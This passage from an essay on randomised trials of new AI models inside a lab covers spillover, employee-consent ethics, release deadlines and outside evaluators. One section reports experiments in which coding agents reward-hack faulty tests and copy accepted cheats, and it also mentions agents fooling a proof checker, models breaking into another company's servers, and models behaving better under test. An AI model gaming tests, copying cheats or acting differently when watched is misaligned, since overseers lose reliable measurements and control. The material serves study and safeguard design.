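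|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 |
| Half | 130 | 110 |
| Everyone | 140 | – |

The comparison within the half-and-half teams would still show 18%. But the lab could now see that people on the old model gain 10% from having teammates on the new one, and that giving the whole team the new model raises its output by 40%.

*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used this design to test a health programme in Honduras, with villages in place of teams and households in place of people. Its analysis assumed that households could affect others only in their own village, and that what mattered was the share of households in the programme, not which households they were. Both assumptions are less plausible in a lab, because code travels between teams more easily than advice travels between villages, and it matters whether the new model goes to a team's lead engineer or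 its newest recruit.

The two-stage design also needs a large sample, and *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) shows how to calculate it. As a rough example, suppose the lab divides its 100 teams into three nearly equal sets, with the same correlation of 0.1 between teammates as before. The smallest effect it could reliably detect between teams where everyone has the new model and teams where nobody does would rise from 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The smallest detectable indirect effect would be about 0.36, because only half of each mixed team is still on the old model. Spillover is probably smaller than that in most teams, so a single trial might well miss it.

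A lab that can only randomise individuals can still learn something about spillover. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) shows how to define and estimate average direct and indirect effects from a single experiment. If each person is assigned independently, these two effects add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of getting the model. That total would help a lab decide whether to expand access from 50% of its staff to 60%, but it is less useful for deciding whether to expand to 100%.

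Giving each group its own copy of the repository would stop most spillover through code. But engineers would have to apply every urgent fix twice and, after a month, merge two versions that had diverged. Paskov and colleagues describe the general difficulty that groups affect each other more when a study resembles real work, while tighter control makes the study less realistic. Separate copies seem worthwhile for a self-contained project, but not for code that the whole lab depends on.

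Competition for chips can be prevented more simply, by giving each group a fixed share in proportion to its size. New-model users then can't slow the other group down. But one group's chips may sit idle while people in the other group wait, and the trial measures the new model's effect only at the current level of computing power per person.

If teams switch back and forth between models, spillover occurs when the effects of one model carry over into the period when the team uses the other. Discarding the data from just after each switch reduces this carryover but shrinks the sample, and it does not help with code written with one model that stays in use after the switch.

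Whichever design the lab chooses, it should label every code change with the model that helped to write it. Labelling takes little effort once the software is in place, and it shows how often people on the old model edit or reuse code written with the new one, though it misses what staff share in conversation. If the logs show both contamination and spillover, the lab needs a more complicated analysis, such as the one in *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2021).

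The day of fixed tasks suggested earlier can help detect spillover, because people working alone on a set task have little chance to affect one another. If the new model gives people a 30% advantage on the fixed tasks but only 18% in their ordinary work, spillover is one possible reason, although the fixed tasks may suit the new model better.

### When misbehaviour spreads between agents

The same problems affect a count of misbehaviour, but the models can also influence each other without human involvement. An agent working on shared code reads what other agents have written there, including their cheats.

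Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily agents copy one another. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it, and told the agents not to try to get around the tests. Agents could submit correct code that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

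In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that could see one another's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

When Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still copied them. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Labelling a cheat as rejected seems to remove the sign that the team tolerates it, but agents can still learn from the code how to do it.

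Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% cheated if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

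That last comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because the warnings reduced both the number of cheating neighbours and the temptation to cheat. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the label are stronger evidence. Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates in a lab's ordinary work could be quite different.

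The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That study also found that agents built on small open models could induce reward hacking in stronger ones, so a lab can't assume that its new model will ignore bad examples from the old one.

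Suppose that in separate workspaces the new model would cheat in 4 sessions out of 10,000 and the old model in 1. In a shared workspace, old-model agents copy half of the new model's cheats, which raises the old model's count to 3. The trial then shows the new model cheating only a third more often than the old one, although it invents cheats four times as often. If the new model copies instead, the existing code may already contain many cheats, and the new model will look worse than it would in a clean workspace. One cheat copied 20 times also adds 20 cases to the count, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

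This kind of spread has also occurred outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one of a group of agents working on mathematical proofs discovered how to fool the proof checker. The trick spread to others through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents resemble the early volunteers who chose a new model for themselves. Vaid's agents did not choose what they saw, so Vaid's experiments are more convincing evidence of spread.

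People can cause a similar problem. If news spreads that the new model has deleted someone's files, engineers on the old model may start supervising their own agents more closely. The old model's incident count would fall, and the new model would look worse by comparison.

A lab can reduce the spread without dividing its whole codebase. It can give each group's agents separate notes, message channels and libraries of past solutions, and let the groups share only code that has passed tests the agents can't see. Starting each job in a fresh session should help too. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. But these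 measures also stop agents from building on what others learned the day before, which may be a large part of the new model's usefulness.

Reviewers should also record whether each cheat was already visible in the files the agent had read, so that the lab can count cheats the agent invented separately from those it copied. The invented cheats are the better basis for comparing the two models. The lab can use the count of copied cheats to see how far a single failure could spread once everyone has the new model.

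When the lab finds a cheat in shared code, it should remove the cheat at once, even though this changes what both groups' agents see for the rest of the trial. Vaid suggests that deleting rejected cheats might work better than labelling them, but has not tested this. If the lab warns agents about the faulty test, it should send the same warning to both groups. A warning works best before anyone has accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

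Training data needs the most care, because the lab can't undo its effects by starting a fresh session or deleting a file. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set makes later models misbehave. Until this is known, the lab would be wise to keep the new model's work out of its training data during the trial, and afterwards to admit only sessions its reviewers have checked.

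## The ethics of experimenting on employees

A lab that replaces its staff's coding tool rarely asks their permission, because choosing tools is an ordinary management decision. If it assigns the new tool at random and then compares people's work, it is also using its staff as subjects in an experiment. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long had rules for experiments on people, but few of those rules bind an AI company.

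### What the research rules cover

In 1979, a US national commission published the Belmont Report, which still shapes most American research ethics. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, the federal health department's copy of the text, sets out three principles:

- **Respect for persons.** People should join a study voluntarily and know enough to decide.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should avoid doing harm, and should make a study's benefits as large and its risks as small as they can.
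- **Justice.** Researchers should share out the burdens and benefits of a study fairly.

Researchers apply the first principle mainly through informed consent. An ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) reviews the plan before the study starts.

The US government made these principles binding through a regulation called the Common Rule. One agency's version, the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A lab that studies its own staff with its own money is therefore usually not covered. The rule could apply if the lab accepted federal funding for the trial, and a university researcher who joined the project might need approval from the university's board. By contrast, the FDA requires drug companies to obtain consent and ethics review for drug trials, whoever pays for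 them.

Even where the Common Rule applies, it covers only research, which the Belmont Report defines as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. Trying something new is not in itself research. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) note that hospitals often class a comparison of two safety reminders as "quality improvement", which the federal research rules do not cover.

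By that standard, a lab that runs a trial only to decide whether to expand access is testing a product, while a lab that plans to publish its uplift figure is probably doing research. The engineers face the same risks either way, so a lab shouldn't be able to avoid an ethics review by keeping its results secret. The Belmont commission recommended review for any activity with an element of research, which seems the better rule for a lab to adopt voluntarily.

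### Why staff find it hard to refuse

An engineer may find it harder to turn down a study run by her employer than one run by a university if she wonders what her manager will think. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* discusses medical staff who join studies at their own workplace, and warns that they may feel pressure if they worry about performance evaluations or promotion. But it considers excessive enthusiasm more likely, because such people believe in the research. Many of an AI lab's staff will similarly be so eager to use the newest model that they skip the part of the notice about monitoring.

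Van den Broek, Wouters and van Delden (2015) distinguish vulnerability from undue influence in their letter *In response to 'Medical Education Research*, which discusses medical students whose own tutors recruit them for studies. Well-paid engineers can usually look after their own interests, but the person who decides their bonus can still unduly influence them.

Suppose the lab gives bonuses to the 80 most productive of its 800 staff, and output follows a bell curve. If the new model raises output by 0.26 standard deviations, the smallest effect the team-based trial could reliably detect, about 49 bonuses will go to the new-model group and 31 to the comparison group. Without the trial, each group could have expected 40, so about nine people in the comparison group would lose a bonus because of the random assignment.

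A manager who read the trial's logs could see how often an engineer asked basic questions, how long she left an agent running while she was away, or what she wrote about a colleague. If staff expect managers to read the logs, some will take their awkward questions to a public chatbot instead. That would make the trial less accurate and could leak the lab's secrets.

A lab with staff in the European Union can't solve these problems by asking everyone to sign a consent form. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, which includes session logs linked to named engineers. Consent is one such basis, but only if people give it freely and can withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fear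 of the consequences. Employers should therefore not rely on consent for most uses of staff data.

The board allows exceptions when employees can refuse without being disadvantaged. In one of its examples, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees who don't want to be filmed can move to equivalent desks elsewhere. A trial is harder to fit into these exceptions if employees who refuse have to keep the old model for longer.

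The lab would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests" than on employees' consent as the legal basis for keeping the logs. It would then have to show that it needs the data and that its interests outweigh those of its staff, who could still object. Because the trial involves systematic monitoring of employees, the lab would probably also have to assess the risks to them in writing beforehand. It could still give people a real choice about taking part.

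### Facebook's experiment and the argument that followed

The best-known dispute over an unannounced company experiment concerns Facebook. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes how the company and Cornell University scientists randomly divided 700,000 users into groups. For one week, some saw slightly more positive language in their news feeds, some saw slightly more negative language, and others saw no change. The researchers wanted to know whether the emotions would spread to what users wrote, and found that they did, though the effect was tiny.

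When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked users for permission. The researchers had treated acceptance of the site's terms as consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, later acknowledged that the Common Rule did not apply to a private company, but expressed concern that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

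Meyer and colleagues think many such reactions are inconsistent. In one of their examples, Pearson Education's software showed encouraging messages to some students, chosen at random, and none to others. Critics condemned the experiment, but probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had shown the messages to everybody. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so showing them to everybody would have been the worse choice.

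Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see how common this reaction is. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 on average and displaying it on posters 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored only 2.74.

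In the scenario closest to a lab's trial, an employer wanted more staff to enrol in a retirement plan. Of the people who read about either one of two policies for doing this, 19.4% objected, compared with 36.8% of those who read about an experiment comparing the two. In the four studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that those affected hadn't been asked or told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had consented to the policies either. Few people objected to randomisation itself. People with science degrees reacted just as strongly, so a lab shouldn't assume that its engineers will be more tolerant.

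Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment when they object to either of the policies it tests. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Then 30% would object to giving everyone a dairy dessert and 30% to giving everyone a peanut dessert, but 60% would object to choosing between them at random. The retirement figures fit this explanation well. If people's objections to the two policies were unrelated, 35% would object to at least one of them, close to the 36.8% who objected to the experiment.

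Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios. The experiments scored 3.48 on average, and each person's less-liked policy scored an estimated 3.44, so people showed no sign of disliking experiments as such. In their own six studies, reported in *Critical condition*, people accepted company experiments whenever they accepted every policy being compared, even if the experiment involved deception or lacked consent. They argue that people objected to Facebook's experiment because of what it did to users.

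Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them, which removed the statistical problem. In four of five scenarios, people on average still rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. In the retirement scenario, 42% rated the experiment below both policies, although 34% ranked it best of the three.

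Attempts to extend the finding have had mixed results. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) presented seven further studies with 5,200 people. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the effect appeared in the one exact repeat of an earlier study but not in the six that used different wording, countries or ways of recruiting people. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that those six studies changed too many things at once to show which mattered.

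Vogt, Heck and colleagues found the effect again in a later survey of 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public, published as *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% of people rated the experiment below both alternatives. Aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people did not believe that experts already knew the answer.

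People may also choose experiments they do not morally prefer. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. Only 39% thought an experiment was the most moral option. But in a second group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. This group was deciding for other people and could earn money by predicting the results, so engineers might be less willing to choose an experiment on themselves.

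A lab should therefore expect some of its staff to dislike a trial even if they would accept either model, and it could run an anonymous poll to find out how many. It can also ask, as *Critical condition* suggests, whether each group's conditions would be acceptable for everybody. Another month with the previous model would be acceptable, and so would a new model that has passed its safety checks. A new model with its monitoring switched off would not be, and giving it to a random half of the staff would not change that.

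Meyer (2019) went further in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a talk based on the paper, arguing that businesses and other organisations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment. This is persuasive when the alternative is to give everyone an untested tool and never learn its effects. But such a duty does not justify keeping the experiment secret. Staff may reasonably want to know about both a trial and a full rollout, and telling them has few drawbacks.

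### Equipoise when the new model is expected to be better

Medical researchers usually require equipoise, meaning real doubt about which group will fare better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this doubt should exist among experts as a whole, so a trial can go ahead even if an individual doctor prefers one treatment.

If speed were all that mattered, many AI labs would fail this test. They release a new model because they expect it to be better, and most engineers would choose it. That expectation may be wrong, as it was for the developers in METR's early-2025 trial, but a lab can't honestly say it has no idea which model its staff will find more useful.

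The equipoise test matters less here than in medicine, where a doctor owes each patient the best available treatment and a patient on the worse drug may die. An employer doesn't owe every engineer the fastest tool, and a month with the previous model does her little harm as long as it doesn't affect her pay or promotion. If the lab protects those, it removes most of the unfairness that equipoise is meant to prevent.

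A model can also harm people who never use it, so the lab can justify the trial only if it is unsure whether the engineers' gain is worth the risk to everyone else. If it already knows the model is too dangerous, nobody should have it. If it knows the model is safe and better, it has no good reason to make anyone wait.

The lab may learn about the benefit before it learns about the risk. A large uplift could be obvious after two weeks, but it takes at least 29 working days to detect that a fault occurring once in 10,000 sessions has doubled in frequency. Once the uplift is clear, staff in the comparison group will want to know why they are still waiting for the model. The lab can fairly answer that it does not yet know whether the model is safe enough, provided it explained at the start that it would wait for both results.

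Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of a talk by Meyer suggests telling patients that nobody knows which of two options is better and asking them to help find out. This may put some people off, as *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a trial when its description admitted such doubt. A lab should still be honest with staff about what it knows, because it will need their trust when the next model arrives.

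### Drawing lots for a scarce model

If a lab can safely give the model to only 50 of its 800 staff this week, the other 750 have to wait, however the 50 are chosen. A lottery gives each person the same 1 in 16 chance, which fits the Belmont principle of treating equals equally. If managers choose, or the most insistent people go first, access may depend on personal friendships.

Some staff have a stronger claim to the new model than others. A security team may need it to fix an urgent flaw, or an engineer with a disability may find it much easier to use. The lab can give a few such people access outside the draw and leave them out of the comparison. If many people have strong claims, the lab can instead raise their odds in the draw. If 200 of the 800 staff have strong claims, a 75% chance for each of them and about a 42% chance for everyone else would still fill 400 places. The lab would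 then compare the models separately among the 200 and among the other 600, and give the second result three times the weight of the first.

The lab could also promise everyone who loses this draw first access to the next model. The next comparison would still be random, because chance decided who lost, although the two groups would enter it with different experience.

If the model has passed its tests and the lab has enough chips for everyone, fairness alone doesn't justify withholding it from 400 people. The lab would also have to learn something important by doing so.

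### People who never joined the trial

Even if every engineer agreed to the trial, the people whose systems the model might damage would have had no say. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to the evaluation that led OpenAI's models to break into its servers. Ethics boards offer such people little protection because they mainly consider a study's subjects, whom the Common Rule defines as people researchers collect information about. The Belmont commission's principle of avoiding harm is broader. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that researchers should not injure one person, whatever the benefit to others.

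How much risk the trial adds depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. Giving the model to 400 people exposes outsiders to roughly half as much risk as giving it to 800, but more than giving it to nobody. A lab that was going to deploy the model anyway makes outsiders safer by running a trial, but it should not use the trial as a reason to deploy sooner.

The lab can't ask outsiders for consent when it doesn't know whom the experiment will affect. It can instead keep the model off the open internet at first, and commit in advance to tell any affected company promptly and pay for the damage. It can also ask one member of its review board to argue on outsiders' behalf.

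### When staff report what they see

Outsiders also depend on a lab's employees to notice problems and speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Kelvin Chan's Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what information was involved.

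The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and according to the letter he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

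The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has good reasons to protect some information, such as unfixed security flaws, and an employee can break a sensible rule with good intentions. But colleagues who don't know what the three employees did wrong can't be sure what they can safely tell an evaluator, so they are likely to say less. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

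Before a trial starts, a lab should put in writing which logs and findings staff may show to an outside evaluator, which details they must remove, and who will answer questions about doubtful cases. It should also promise not to dismiss anyone for following those rules or the answers they get. Without that promise, staff have one more reason not to report a new model's failures.

### Protections for staff

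The lab should tell all 800 staff about the trial at least a week or two before the draw. The notice should explain that chance decides who gets the model, how long the others will wait, what the logs record and who can read them. It should also describe the known risks and what would end the trial early. Preferably, the notice should come from someone other than people's own managers. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties"* suggests avoiding direct recruitment where it might put pressure on staff, and giving junior employees an independent adviser.

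Employees should also be able to opt out, ideally before random assignment. Opting out then can't make the two groups differ, although the result will no longer describe the whole staff. After assignment, anyone given the new model should be free to return to the old one without giving a reason. The lab can still count them in their original group for the intention-to-treat effect. If an employee wants their data removed from the analysis, the lab should agree and report how many people in each group made that request. Employees can't opt out of safety monitoring while they use the new model, because the monitoring protects other people.

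A lab needs to do more than promise that the trial won't affect performance reviews. In the earlier example, the lab could award 40 bonuses within each group, so that nobody competes for one with people who have a different model. It could also base reviews for the trial period on work done before the draw. The lab should not blame engineers for what the model did if they followed the rules.

Other workplace studies offer precedents for limiting access to the logs. In *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, the managers who sent invitations could not see participants' data, and employers could not find out who had taken part. In *Fostering Healthier Interpersonal Dynamics*, a study of nurses, one of the researchers was the participants' superior, so only a researcher from another institution contacted them and handled their information.

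An AI lab can't hide who has the new model, but it can stop managers from seeing individual results. The analysts can work with code numbers instead of names. Safety reviewers need to read whole sessions, but they should look up a name only when they have to act on an incident. Because teams have only eight people, the lab should not give managers results for individual teams. It should set a date for deleting the logs and say in the notice whether it will use them to investigate deliberate wrongdoing.

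People who don't depend on the model's success should review the plan before the lab randomly assigns staff to groups, and they should have the power to delay the trial. The Common Rule requires an ethics board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. A lab could follow that model and add a member elected by its staff. If the lab runs a trial with every new model, the board can approve a standard plan once and then review only the changes, such as wider permissions for the model or a longer wait before the comparison group gets access.

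## Deadlines, disclosure and outside checks

Even if a review board approves a careful plan for a trial, the lab may never carry it out because the next release is only weeks away. If the lab does run the trial, outsiders have to decide whether to trust a company's measurements of its own product.

### Why trials miss release dates

A trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 illustrates the timing problem, because AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial randomly assigned 153 biology novices to use either AI models or only the internet, and had them attempt basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks. AI seemed to help with some individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the three core tasks together, which surprised most experts.

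Companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after its training ends, so an eight-week study comes too late to inform the release decision. Preparation takes even longer. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark. One of the organisers thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can manage them well, rather than money.

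A lab that studies its own staff can skip much of this preparation. Its participants are already employees, the tasks are their normal work, and the lab can reuse its plan for the next model. The trial is harder to shorten. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, long enough for a one-month trial of uplift. But if the lab needs 29 working days to find out whether a rare fault has doubled in frequency, it would get the answer only days before the announcement.

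The same organiser proposes running in-depth trials outside the release cycle, perhaps twice a year at first, with several models in each. Companies would keep running quick benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. If policymakers needed constant evidence, organisers could run a trial continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out.

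This proposal makes sense only if a company can respond to bad trial results by tightening its safeguards after a release. That is only partly true of internal use, because some of a model's actions can't be undone. A twice-yearly trial would therefore come too late to help decide whether a particular model should have wide permissions. For models released between trials, the lab could replay old sessions and give access to a small group first.

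### The cost of making half the staff wait

Managers racing against other companies may feel they can't keep a better tool from half their staff. Greenblatt's suggested formula for AI progress gives a rough idea of how much a trial would delay the lab. Suppose the new model lets each person do 10% more work and the number of chips stays the same. Over a month, the lab's progress would be about 3.6% faster if all 800 staff had the model and about 1.8% faster if only 400 did, so the trial would set the lab back by about half a day.

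The lab would lose more time by waiting if the new model were much better. If the model sped up everyone's work by a factor of 1.8, as in METR's pilot on a task that suited agents unusually well, the lab would lose about three and a half days. That may be acceptable twice a year, but over six models it would add up to three weeks.

Both estimates assume that the lab would otherwise have given everyone the model on the first day. A lab that planned to start with 50 people and expand gradually might lose nothing, because the trial could give more people access in the first weeks than the original plan would have. The trial also saves money if it shows that an expensive new model is no better than the old one for most of the lab's work.

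### Fixing the plan before the results arrive

A high uplift figure helps a lab sell its model, but a lab whose safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration may prefer a low one. If the lab can choose between lines of code, completed changes, time and survey answers after seeing the data, it can probably find a measure that gives the result it wants.

Registering the trial removes most of this freedom. Before the draw, the lab deposits a dated plan that names the main outcome, the number of people, the method of analysis and the reasons for excluding anyone. The lab can also record what its staff expect the trial to find. Active Site collected forecasts in this way, so it could show how far its result was from what experts expected.

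A public plan might reveal that an unreleased model exists. The Open Science Framework, a registry that many researchers use, can keep a plan private for up to four years. Alternatively, the lab could publish only a hash of the plan, the kind of short fingerprint that annawang proposed for checkpoints, and release the plan later. But a dishonest lab could publish hashes of ten plans, each with a different main outcome, and then reveal only the plan that worked. An outside evaluator should therefore hold a copy of every plan.

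Medical researchers have standard checklists for planning and reporting trials. SPIRIT lists 34 items that a trial's plan should contain, and CONSORT lists 30 for the report of its results. Under CONSORT, the report should also include a diagram showing how many people entered each group, how many left and why, so that readers can see whether far more people dropped out of one group. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extend the checklists to medical trials of AI systems. Researchers following them should state the system's version, describe how people used it and analyse its errors.

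AI safety researchers have not agreed on a reporting standard for uplift trials. A lab could start with CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI, and add the model's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, the model the comparison group used, the monitor's settings and each group's share of the chips. Without these details, readers could not tell when two labs had reported the same uplift for quite different setups.

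The plan should also specify which results will lead the lab to expand access and which will make it pause. The lab should not expand access just because the trial finds "no significant difference" in misbehaviour, since a short trial is likely to find none even if the new model is considerably worse. If each group has 5 confirmed serious cases, the new model could still be misbehaving up to about 3.5 times as often as the old one. With 16 cases in each group, that upper limit falls to twice as often. If the old model has one such case per 10,000 sessions, reaching 16 would take about 20 working days, or longer if cases cluster among a few people.

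A lab could agree on rules like these, applying the first row that fits:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case at severity 4 | Withdraw the model from everybody the same day |
| Severity-3 cases clearly more common with the new model | Pause access and investigate |
| Upper limit on severity-3 cases below twice the old model's rate | Give the model to all staff |
| Anything else | Keep the groups as they are for two more weeks, then ask the review board |

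The lab should publish the result even if the new model makes no measurable difference. In the team-based trial described earlier, an estimated gain would have to exceed about 0.18 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.1 and labs published only significant gains, every published figure would be at least 80% too high.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has assessed Anthropic several times in 2026, on quite different terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of a report the company published in August. The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, discussed earlier, went much deeper. In October, the company also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An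 update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

| Assessment | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
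| Acceleration | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Access announced in October | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No veto, but can require some redactions |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for the acceleration study from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the data included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

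Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a description of how Anthropic had sped up its research might help a competitor do the same. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

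The redactions still matter, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check how METR interpreted the missing evidence. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

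A randomised trial would be easier to publish. Its main results are ratios, such as 12% more completed work and 0.8 times as many serious incidents, each with a margin of error. Readers could learn something from them about how good the model is, but not how the lab trained it or how many chips it owns. A lab worried about revealing even that much could delay publication by three months.

### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

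The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out detail that was in the private version. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

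The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. Publishing the estimate with its range would have shown them this and helped them see why METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also find a weak argument for a sound conclusion. When METR reviewed the February report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

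These reports are sometimes the public's only way to learn what a lab uses internally. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Tests that outsiders run before a public release would never cover such a model.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that labs immediately start hosting independent evaluators, with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It argues that a model's risks depend on how its developer uses it internally, which evaluators can't see from outside. GovAI wants evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the lab monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. It recommends that this work be continuous,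 with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

Uplift is not on that list, but evaluators with such access could make a randomised trial much more credible. They could keep the registered plan, run the random draw of teams and check that the logs are equally complete for both groups. They could also regrade a random sample of the sessions the lab had cleared. If they regraded 60 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the lab's clearances were wrong.

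Because models may behave better when they detect signs of a test, Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them study what happens inside the model as well as what it writes.

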